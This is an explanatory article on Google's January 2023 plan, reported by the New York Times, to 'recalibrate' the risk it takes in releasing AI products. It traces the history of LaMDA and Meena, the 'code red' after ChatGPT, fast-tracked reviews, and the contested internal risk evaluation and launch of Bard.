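# Google's 2023 plan to "recalibrate" the risk it takes in releasing AI

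## Google's caution about chatbots before the report

In January 2023 The New York Times published Nico Grant's *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, which drew on an internal Google slide presentation. According to the slides, the company planned more than 20 new artificial intelligence (AI) products and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take in releasing the technology. OpenAI, a much smaller company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT seven weeks before the report. People who worry about the dangers of AI still cite the report as evidence that competition makes companies less cautious.

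Google had a working chatbot by January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released, but at the end of 2022 the public still could not talk freely with it or its successor.

### How a language model goes wrong

All these chatbots use large language models. Engineers make one by training a neural network on a very large amount of text until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the opening of a conversation, the network then produces a likely continuation, one token at a time. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this kind with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which Google's researchers trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. The name stands for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

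Nothing in this training rewards truth as such. A model given the first sentences of a news article will continue in a brisk, confident journalistic style, because news articles are written that way, but the facts in the continuation may have no source. Thoppilan and colleagues give an example in which the model's first draft of a reply about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne included the claim that she had inspired Miró. But Gascoigne held her first solo exhibition in the early 1970s, after Miró's active years, which had begun in 1918, were over. The claim looks like a fact from art history, so a reader would have to check the dates to catch the error.

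Abusive text has the same cause. The training text contains prejudice and abuse, and a model that predicts the text well will reproduce some of both. Thoppilan and colleagues found that replies became more sensible as the model grew, but safety hardly improved until they trained it further on human judgements. Paid workers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, sometimes trying to provoke unsafe replies, and other workers marked the replies that broke a list of safety rules. The researchers used these marks to train the model to score its own candidate replies. The system dropped any candidate below a safety threshold and ranked the rest for quality. For factual claims, the researchers also trained the model to query a search system and revise its draft using the results.

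These measures helped a good deal, but LaMDA still fell short of human performance on safety and sourcing. In tests, 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the outside world could be traced to a known source, though the source itself might be wrong. The testers mostly found common failures, and the researchers warned that rare ones might be severe. They called their work a recipe for eventually making versions fit for production.

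### Meena and LaMDA

LaMDA grew out of an earlier chatbot called Meena, which the Google engineer Daniel De Freitas had begun as a side project. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena publicly. It had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Human judges marked each reply on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people, and scored far higher than the other chatbots in the comparison.

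The researchers did not score Meena for safety. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in the announcement that accompanied the paper, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, that Google was not releasing a public demonstration for the time being because safety and bias were difficult to address, but might share the model in the coming months to help other researchers.

The fullest account of the events behind this statement is a Wall Street Journal article of March 2023, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Meena's developers wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its early model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said that Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google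 spokesman said more vaguely that the chatbot had been through many reviews, which had barred wider releases for various reasons. A Times article of April 2023, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, cites three people with knowledge of the process who said that Google had judged Meena too risky. The 2020 announcement gave much the same reason, so Google can hardly have made it up later to excuse being slow.

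Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the network design that ChatGPT also uses, then joined the project. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, showed an audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Another team experimented with LaMDA inside Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. If each of them asked the model one question a month, one harmful answer in a million would mean 500 harmful answers a month. Executives stopped short of a public demonstration. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot, and in late 2021 they left to found their own chatbot company.

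In 2022 Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he published conversations with its chatbot LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Lemoine told the Journal that Google had come close to releasing LaMDA that May but dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. This is his own account of his influence, and Google has said only that his concerns lacked merit and that he broke its confidentiality rules. In August 2022 Google let outsiders try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in structured scenarios, as Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explains.

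### Principles and reviewers

The principles that Meena failed to meet dated from 2018. Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense for software to identify possible drone targets, and Pichai responded with seven AI Principles. As listed in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, they require AI applications to benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six. These principles were too general to settle whether a chatbot with LaMDA's error rate was fit for release, so that decision required judgment.

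The Responsible Innovation team under Jen Gennai was responsible for checking products against the principles. A separate panel of senior executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council, reviewed plans for sensitive new technology. It is less clear how much power either body had to enforce its decisions. An April 2023 Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, cites two employees as saying that ethics review of products was almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, the cloud business, and sensitive areas such as biometrics or products for children. If that is right, LaMDA was kept from the public mostly by the judgement of executives, who could change their minds without breaking any rule.

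Google's treatment of its own critics makes it harder to describe the company as simply careful. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, left in December 2020 and February 2021 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said that Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it to colleagues, which Google denied. Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by copying work emails to a personal account.

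### Why Google held back

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and at a staff meeting in December, Google's employees asked why their company had nothing like it on the market. CNBC obtained the answers, and all other accounts of the meeting depend on its report. According to Bienasz, in *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'*, one employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, replied that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* reports that Dean also raised accuracy, saying that such models "can make stuff up" and joking that one might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. Pichai said that Google needed to be "bold and responsible".

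Neither man was defending a refusal to release. Dean said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", and Pichai promised a good deal for 2023. (When TIME later asked Pichai the employee's question about a missed opportunity, he admitted that anyone who runs a company wishes to have been first.)

The executives' answers combine different motives. One was concern about harm to users through falsehood, abuse or bias. This was the reason Google gave in 2020, and James Manyika, its senior vice president of technology and society, gave a version of it publicly in December 2022. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes him on the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

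A bad answer could also damage Google's reputation. People use a search engine because they trust it, and if a Google chatbot produced abuse, they might trust the company's other products less. OpenAI had no such brand to protect. Google's executives also had earlier failures to consider. In 2015 the company's photo service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas, and in 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into praising Hitler.

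Google also had a financial reason for caution. Digital advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, and much of that depends on people clicking links beside their search results. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a rival start-up, told the Times that people who get a perfect answer from Google every time "won't click on any ads." Publishers could also object, because a chatbot that summarizes their pages gives readers less reason to visit them. The Journal reported that executives wanted any such feature to avoid upsetting website owners, in part by including links to sources.

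It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the Times podcast Hard Fork, Kevin Roose asked Pichai how far safety explained why Google had not released Bard, its chatbot built on LaMDA, in 2022. Pichai answered, "It's tough to say," then talked about the product engineering that makes people want to use a chatbot. Later in the interview, he named publishers as one of many reasons to be careful with Bard.

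The mixture of motives matters because a rival's success affects each one differently. ChatGPT did not make LaMDA more truthful, so a company that cared only about harm to users had little new reason to release it. The risk to Google's reputation shrank, since millions of people were evidently willing to put up with a chatbot's mistakes. Pichai conceded on the podcast that this reception had surprised Google, which had perhaps focused more on where the models go wrong. Holding back a chatbot protects search advertising only while no other company offers one.

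### The code red

In December 2022, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in the Times that ChatGPT's release had led Google's management to declare a "code red". Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had attended a series of meetings on AI strategy and had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned teams in research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release new AI products ahead of a conference in May 2023.

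After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives of the Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. Gennai, who was there, later summed up his message for her staff as "This is the company priority," according to a recording that the Times reviewed. She said some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. Bloomberg, which interviewed 18 current and former workers, dates the change in Google's willingness to take risks to the same month, before the public knew of any slide presentation.

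Fortune (2023) reported that Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's senior vice president in charge of search, testified about the technology at the US Justice Department's antitrust trial against the company: "We were keeping it behind the covers, but were gradually developing it." The department argued that this hesitation gave way to the code red once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and its plan to build ChatGPT into the Bing search engine, became public. The dates do not fit that account well, because Microsoft presented the new Bing in February 2023 and Grant and Metz had reported the code red the previous December. Microsoft may have added to the pressure, but ChatGPT's popularity was enough to start the code red.

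Accounts also differ on who declared the code red. Grant and Metz attributed it to "management". The January report named Pichai himself, according to the summary in ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. On the podcast, at the end of March 2023, Pichai laughed at the question and said, "I did not issue a code red." He acknowledged that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and said he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency". His denial contradicts the January report's wording but not Grant and Metz's December wording.

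## What the January 2023 report said

The Times published the story on 20 January 2023, with Nico Grant as its only named author. People often mistakenly credit Cade Metz too, probably because he and Grant wrote the December story about the code red.

Grant relied on Google's slide presentation, unnamed people with knowledge of the company's plans, and a few named sources. Nearly everything in the story about risk and review comes from the slides alone. None of the people in the story explains what the wording of the slides meant.

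### The founders and the product plans

The story opens with Google's founders, Page and Brin, who gave up their daily roles there in 2019. In December 2022 they met with executives several times at Pichai's invitation. Two people with knowledge of the meetings, who were not allowed to discuss them, told the Times that the founders had reviewed Google's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into the search engine. Pichai later confirmed to Hard Fork that he had called the founders and "had a few meetings with them", and said that Brin had been spending time with the company's engineers. Grant gives no source for the statement that Pichai himself declared the code red, which Pichai denied in the same interview.

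The people quoted by name mostly give background. Vic Gundotra, a former senior vice president, recalled that when he showed Page a new Gmail feature around 2008, Page asked why it could not write the email by itself. D. Sivakumar, a former Google research director, said Google was at "a moment of significant vulnerability", but added that the company had overcome challenges before. He had helped found a start-up that makes search technology for online shops, so he was not a disinterested observer. Neither man discussed how Google reviews its products.

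The product plans have the best sourcing in the story. Grant cites the slides and two people with knowledge of the plans for the claim that Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Engadget's *Google may soon demo an AI Search chatbot amid pressure from ChatGPT* and a similar summary by Search Engine Land repeat the claim but attribute it to the Times, so they do not confirm it independently.

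According to the slides, the consumer products included:

- Image Generation Studio, which creates and edits images
- a third version of AI Test Kitchen, the app in which outsiders could already try LaMDA
- Shopping Try-on, a shopping feature
- a green-screen tool for making YouTube backgrounds
- a wallpaper maker for Google's Pixel phone
- Maya, an application that displays shoes in 3D
- a tool that summarises a video by generating a new one

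For software developers and other companies, Google planned to offer image-creation technology and MakerSuite, a set of tools for building AI prototypes in a web browser. A tool called Colab + Android Studio would generate, complete and fix code for Android apps, and Google was working on another code generator called PaLM-Coder 2.

Most of these are narrow tools. A wallpaper maker can go wrong in far fewer ways than a chatbot that will discuss anything, although an image generator can produce fake or abusive pictures. The story does not mention Bard, which Google announced 17 days later. It names LaMDA, which Google had already offered to a small number of people, as a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT. Among the products still being planned, the search demonstration is the closest to a rival, and Grant dates it only to "this year".

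The slides also show that the Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members included Jeff Dean and Kent Walker, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release and reviewed products that Google expected to present at its conference in May. Google's teams could hardly have conceived all of these products in that time, so ChatGPT probably sped up a good deal of work that was already under way.

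### Faster reviews

According to the presentation, Pichai had tried to speed up product approval reviews. Google had set up a fast-track process called the Green Lane and pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve upcoming AI products more quickly.

Grant does not report how the Green Lane sped up reviews, how much time it saved, or whether reviewers could still refuse a product. Google could have shortened the queue, for example by adding reviewers or removing duplicate approvals, which would leave the check as strong as before. It could also have had reviewers examine each product less closely, which would weaken the check. Grant's use of "approve" rather than "decide on" suggests that Google expected reviewers to approve the products, but the wording is his and may not reflect the slides.

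At the end of March 2023, Casey Newton, co-host of the podcast Hard Fork, asked Pichai about the Green Lane and whether safety checks still applied. Pichai did not deny that it existed. He said that bottlenecks form when many parts of a large company move at once, and that Google was trying to be efficient and avoid bureaucracy. He also said that Google's commitment to privacy, safety and responsible AI would be "unwavering", and that it could have put some of its products on the market earlier. Pichai was describing shorter waits, but he gave no detail that an outsider could check.

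Google also planned to find ways for the teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews. This is reasonable in some ways, since the people who build a system often know its weaknesses best and can test it long before a central team sees it. But they also want their product to launch. Newton said on the podcast that, as he understood it, the code red had tied promotions and bonuses for many employees to goals related to AI. If he was right, some developers would have had a personal stake in the results of their own reviews.

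Grant does not report whether self-review would replace the central reviewers or come before them. Replacing them would be a much larger change, but if ethics review was already as voluntary as Bloomberg's sources said, Google would have been removing a check that teams could often avoid anyway.

### One word from the slides

The passage that made the story famous comes right after the plan for self-review. As the Khaleej Times reprinted it, Google "will 'recalibrate' the level of risk it is willing to take" when it releases the technology. Grant attributes this to the presentation but quotes only the word "recalibrate" and paraphrases the rest. His paraphrase may follow the slides closely, but readers cannot tell whether the slides used the phrase "level of risk" or gave a reason for the change.

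The Deccan Herald reprint of the story omits the Green Lane, self-review and the recalibration, as well as a comparison of Google's content filters with OpenAI's. It keeps the product list and the slides' list of risks.

"Recalibrating" risk could mean taking more of it or less. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took the word to mean "increase", and the context supports him. The same passage describes faster approvals and developers who review their own work. A company preparing more than 20 products would be unlikely to make those changes if it wanted to take less risk.

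*Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave to the Associated Press four weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Ghahramani asked whether Google wanted to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" and answered "no, not at this stage". The plans in the slides did include controls, so they do not contradict him outright, but they show that Google had become much more willing to release such tools to the public.

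The size of the change is much harder to judge than its direction, because Grant does not report how much risk Google accepted before or how much it meant to accept afterwards. "Recalibrate" could mean a general loosening of standards. It could also mean that Google would replace one strict standard for all products with a separate one for each, which would still increase risk overall but leave the most sensitive products protected.

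According to the passage, Google had already established the Green Lane, but self-review and the recalibration were things it "will" do. The story is therefore good evidence of what Google intended in January 2023, but it does not show that the company then released anything it would previously have held back. Grant wrote that the consequences of the more streamlined approach were not yet clear.

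### What the slides meant by risk

The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks, all of which could bring Google lawsuits or penalties. A language model can reproduce copyrighted text from its training data or reveal personal details about people mentioned in it. The slides proposed filtering answers to remove copyrighted material and stopping the models from sharing information that identifies individuals.

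Google already faced numerous government inquiries and lawsuits accusing it of anti-competitive behaviour, a problem that filters can do little about. It expected governments to examine its AI products as well. In the slides Grant quotes, Google foresaw "increased pressure on AI regulatory efforts" because of concerns about misinformation, harmful content, bias and copyright.

The slides covered harm to users separately, and Google set different release bars for different products. For the search demonstration, the priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. The bar was lower for other products and services, where Google would try to curb hate and toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. For example, it would block certain words to avoid hate speech and try to minimise other problems. Blocking words is crude, because people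 can write hateful sentences without any of the blocked words, and a victim of abuse may need to use one to describe what happened.

Being strictest about search made commercial sense. Dexter Thillien, a technology analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". Factual accuracy isn't an issue for a tool that draws wallpaper. But the lower standard also applied to hateful and dangerous content, which can matter as much in an image generator as in a search engine.

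Grant uses "lower" to compare the search demonstration with Google's other planned products. He does not compare either with the standard Google applied in 2020 or 2021. The passage shows that Google was willing to release some products that it expected to cause some harm, but it does not by itself show that the company had become more willing to do so. The evidence for that is the word "recalibrate" and the changes to review.

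Grant also cites Google's own analysis of how well its tools identified hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content. The tools did worse than OpenAI's in all four categories and were less accurate than humans. A company can use such tools to block a harmful answer before the user sees it, much as LaMDA dropped its unsafe candidate replies.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI reported its own figures, and equally good filters can score differently if companies test them on different material. Grant gives no numbers, so the size of the gap is unknown. The finding also covers only the detection of offensive content, not false statements, the weakness Dean had joked about in December. Even so, Google had little reason to make its own tools look worse than they were. It was trying to catch up with OpenAI and planned to release products faster, while its own analysis rated its filters below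 OpenAI's.

In Grant's story, the risk that Google planned to recalibrate consisted of lawsuits, regulation, offensive content and falsehood. He reports nothing about AI that escapes human control, helps someone build a weapon or threatens human survival. He may have left something out, but the risks he lists suit the products, which were mostly tools for images, video and code. When the hosts of Hard Fork asked Pichai how likely it was that more advanced AI would destroy humanity, he placed that outcome within "a spectrum of possibilities" and said he would never dismiss such concerns.

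### Google's response

Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the company continued to test its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe" and looked forward to sharing more of it soon. She added that AI would benefit individuals, businesses and communities, and that Google was considering the technology's broader effects on society. She did not confirm or deny any details of the slides.

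Lin's words were almost certainly a stock statement. O'Brien quotes nearly the same sentence from her on 1 February 2023, in response to a different story. CNBC had reported on an internal memo instructing one of Google's AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. When Gizmodo asked Google to confirm details of that report, Lin sent a longer version of the statement that also cited the company's AI Principles and did not directly answer the questions.

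Pichai had a better opportunity to correct the record in his March interview, where he disputed the claim about the code red. He did not dispute the founders' meetings or the Green Lane. The hosts did not ask him about "recalibrate", so his silence on that word is only weak evidence that the report was accurate. Neither the Khaleej Times nor the Deccan Herald reprint reproduces the slides, so readers of either have only Grant's account of them.

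## How Google reviewed and released Bard

### The hundred-day deadline

Bard is the best available test of the plan in the slides because Google had declined for years to release a similar chatbot. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, quote Raghavan's explanation at the antitrust trial that it was "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity". If those problems remained when Google released Bard, the company was accepting a risk it had previously refused.

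In December 2022, Kent Walker told the Advanced Technology Review Council to fast-track AI projects. That month, Google also gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. Wired reported the deadline in 2025, after speaking to Hsiao and more than 50 current and former employees. According to Quartz's summary of the article, Hsiao said that Google was asking for "quality over speed, but fast". Bard opened on 21 March 2023, 100 days after 11 December, so her team met the deadline or came close.

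A team can meet a deadline without lowering its standards for release if it makes the product smaller, which Google did to some extent with Bard. But a fixed date makes it harder to object, because a reviewer who finds a serious fault in the last weeks is asking the company to miss that date.

### Gennai's thresholds

Jen Gennai also called a meeting of her Responsible Innovation team that December and told them that releasing products faster might require some compromises, according to Bloomberg's April 2023 investigation. OnMSFT reports that Google scores its products in several areas to judge whether they are ready for the public, and requires 100% in some, such as child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and that this would be enough for a launch. According to Futurism, she contrasted that figure with 99%.

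This is the one numerical example of a changed release bar at Google, and it is hard to interpret. If the score is the share of test questions that a product answers without bias, lowering the bar from 99% to 80% or 85% would raise the allowed failures from 1 in 100 to between 15 and 20 in 100. But the score could be the share of items completed on a checklist, or a reviewer's overall rating, and then this comparison would not apply. A chatbot that assumes every nurse is a woman could also get the same score as one that produces racial abuse.

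It is also unclear whether 99% had been a firm requirement or was Gennai's shorthand for near perfection. Gennai's "or something" does not sound like a written policy. The reports do not give Bard's score, so nobody outside Google can tell whether Bard would have failed under the old standard.

Even a score of 100% for child safety would mean only that Google found no failures in its tests, because a chatbot can produce an unlimited number of replies and testers can check only some of them. A chatbot that passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

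Even so, the remarks fit the slides' plan to hold products to different standards for different harms. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee described a similar ranking much more harshly, saying that Google had stopped caring about fairness and would release almost anything that did not produce child sexual abuse material or harm a politician in a way that hurt the company's image. This account goes further than Gennai's figures, since a company enforcing an 80% threshold would still reject some products for bias.

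### The announcement and the telescope

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023 in a Google post titled *An important next step on our AI journey*. Google opened Bard to "trusted testers" and promised the public access "in the coming weeks". It said it would combine the testers' feedback with its own tests to ensure Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". Pichai suggested using Bard to explain discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old.

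Coulter (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad*, that Google used the same example in a short animated advertisement on Twitter. In one answer, Bard wrongly credited the telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Coulter wrote that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such pictures in 2004.

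The error was unsurprising, since it resembles LaMDA's claim about Rosalie Gascoigne and Miró, which Google's researchers had published a year earlier. But Google chose the question and could check the answer before publishing it, which suggests that nobody checked the advertisement properly. The error reveals little about how thoroughly Google had tested Bard for dangerous or abusive replies. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake".

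Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) attributes the fall to both Bard's error and a company event that "failed to dazzle", which together fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Investors were therefore reacting to more than Google's carelessness, and some may have wanted it to move faster.

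### Whether Google rushed

Microsoft presented its new version of Bing on 7 February, the day after Pichai's post. At the antitrust trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn't Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023), the government lawyer David Dahlquist suggested that Google had rushed Bard out in response to Microsoft. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search at Google, rejected this but admitted that Bard had given "a wrong answer". According to Verdict, she also said that Microsoft's announcement had contained errors and that the technology was "very nascent" and made mistakes: "That's why we've been hesitant to put it forward."

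Danny Goodwin, an editor who covers the search industry, did not believe her. In Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*, he recalls that his publication reported Microsoft's plans for Bing on 4 January, and that on 2 February Microsoft invited one of his colleagues to a briefing on the 7th. Google then suddenly published news of its own less than 24 hours before Microsoft's event, although it had no product to show.

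Goodwin has a good case about the announcement, since Google could have chosen many other days and probably didn't pick the eve of Microsoft's event by accident. But Google had been planning to release something soon. Pichai had told investors the week before that the public would get Google's latest AI "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

Reid has a better case about the product. Google opened Bard six weeks after Microsoft's presentation, so if it was trying to release a chatbot before Microsoft, it failed. But her denial concerned only Microsoft. Google had set the 100-day deadline in response to ChatGPT, two months before the new Bing appeared, so ChatGPT alone could have led it to rush Bard.

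She was also testifying in Google's defence, and admitting that Google had rushed once it faced competition would have helped the government. The Justice Department argued that Google had held back AI to protect its search monopoly, and that its speed after Microsoft began competing proved this. According to Alba and Nylen, the department needed to show some harm to consumers, and showing deliberate delay was one way to do so.

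### "Please do not launch"

Before Bard opened to the public, Google asked its employees to test it and send feedback. Bloomberg, drawing on internal documents and interviews with workers, found that Google mostly ignored the feedback, according to 9to5Google's *Googlers say Bard AI is 'useless'*. One tester called Bard a "pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". Bloomberg also described more serious complaints that Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its advice on scuba diving could get a diver killed.

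In February, an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* reports that 7,000 employees viewed the message. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* reports that many of them agreed with it, but the view count doesn't show how many. The employee mainly complained that Bard gave bad answers, which is a reason to doubt its value as well as its safety.

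Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had carried out enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Some thought the faster pace was an improvement. These views can be consistent with the complaints, because a chatbot can be unreliable about facts and still produce less abuse than its rivals. But Google had judged Meena against its own principles. Comparing Bard with competitors is a different standard, because it allows a company to release a flawed product once a competitor has released a worse one.

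### The March risk evaluation

In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. Bloomberg reported that they thought the chatbot wasn't ready because it could cause harm, and that Gennai overruled them. The Times published an account in April 2023, based on internal documents and information from 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Two people familiar with the process told the paper that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai had removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

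Gennai disputed both accounts. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* quotes her as saying that this group approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the Times that reviewers had no say in whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions in their document and listed more risks.

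The former employee who spoke to Fox Business gave much the same account as the Times, saying that the reviewers called Bard unsafe and that Gennai edited their responses before sending them to the leadership. This person dismissed her argument that a preview did not need the usual review steps. Google replied that these were old claims reflecting "a single former employee's view". That may be true of the Fox Business account, but the Times attributed the central allegation to two people. The anonymous sources may overlap, so the three news reports cannot be counted as independent confirmations.

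In 2025 Google told Wired that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against releasing Bard. This can be true even if the Times's account is accurate. If reviewers had no say over experiments, as Gennai maintained, then her team had no role in approving or blocking Bard, and Google's statement does not cover it. Or, if she removed the recommendation against release before the evaluation left her team, the team never formally made one.

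Gennai and the Times's sources agree that she changed the document. She could have added new risks to the list while softening the description of others, and the edits she described as "correcting mistaken assumptions" may be the same ones the reviewers said played down the danger. A reader would need both versions of the document to decide between the two accounts.

Their real disagreement is over whether the reviewers were entitled to object. All these accounts leave out the most important fact, which is whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If they knew, they weighed the objection and rejected it, which is ordinary for executives. If Gennai's edits kept the objection from them, they approved Bard without hearing the reviewers' most important conclusion.

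The reviewers could have been wrong. The former employee told Fox Business that many of them had no technical background and did not understand how the systems worked. Google assigned reviews through an online form and set no deadline unless a launch was pending. Product teams could refuse to run tests that reviewers asked for, and when some employees wanted to examine Bard's training data because early results worried them, their request was denied. If this is accurate, it casts doubt on the reviewers' judgment, and even more on Google's assurances about its review process.

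### The release as an "experiment"

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and Britain who signed up for it. Google's announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, calls Bard "an early experiment" and acknowledges that it can repeat stereotypes and present false information confidently. It gives the example of an answer in which Bard got the scientific name of a common houseplant wrong.

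Several precautions limited the harm Bard could do. The sign-up restricted how many people could use it at first. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, because a model bases each reply on the earlier ones and can drift further off course as the conversation continues. Users often saw several drafts of an answer, and a "Google it" button helped them check it against search results. These last two features didn't correct Bard's errors, so users still had to notice them.

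Google used a lightweight version of LaMDA for Bard because, Pichai said, it needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people. Google's own tests of LaMDA had shown that a smaller model is not necessarily safer.

Google called Bard an "experiment", which warned users but, by Gennai's account, also took away the reviewers' say over the launch. That rule is troubling if the company can decide for itself what counts as an experiment. Pichai had already called Bard "experimental" on 6 February, so Google does not seem to have invented the label in March to get around the reviewers. Google told the Times that it had limited the release because of its internal debates, so the objections may have had some effect even though they did not stop the launch.

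Google also distinguished Bard from its search engine. CNBC reported that before the release, the product lead Jack Krawczyk told employees that for "search-oriented journeys" Google already had a product, "it's called search". This confused employees, because executives had repeatedly said that the technology could be integrated with search. The distinction may have made Bard easier to release, because the slides set the strictest standard for the search demonstration, and a chatbot that Google did not regard as a search product could fall under a lower one. No reporting shows that Google made the distinction for that reason.

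Google moved more carefully with search than with Bard. In October 2023, seven months after Bard opened, Raghavan testified that the version of search with AI-written answers was available only in the United States, India and Japan. Users had to opt in, and Google showed them a disclaimer about the version's limitations.

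## How the report became an example of a race, and what has happened since

### The first reactions

On 22 January 2023, two days after the Times story, Michael Huang (2023) posted excerpts from it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss catastrophic risks from AI. His title said that Google would "recalibrate" the risk "due to competition with OpenAI". He called this evidence that a race between Google and Microsoft-backed OpenAI was "eroding ethics and safety". Huang also quoted a TIME interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, urged competitors to be more careful. He concluded that Alphabet was speeding up a technology that its own subsidiary considered dangerous.

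Grant's paraphrase of the slides gives no reason for the recalibration, so the words "due to competition" are Huang's inference. The inference is reasonable, since the whole story is about Google's response to ChatGPT.

Many of the commenters shared Huang's alarm, and one wanted to pause all advanced AI research. On LessWrong, however, a commenter pointed out that Google seemed mostly worried about fines and about lagging OpenAI in filtering offensive content. Those "aren't humanity-dooming concerns", the commenter wrote, so it would not matter much if Google ignored them. The same commenter still thought the story showed exactly the dynamic that AI safety researchers had predicted, and wanted the companies to agree in advance on requirements that none of them would skip in their hurry. Another was surprised that Google seemed to be reacting to a threat to its search advertising rather than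 trying to build human-level AI. Someone replied that any company would respond if a rival threatened its main source of income.

Google was reacting to a product from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the plan on Twitter. He wrote that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", called the news disappointing, and promised that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking" as its models became more powerful. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" among the company's concerns. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4. It also recruited forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the race. It had learned from its recent releases that a quiet launch may not help much when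 a product gives people easy access to something new.

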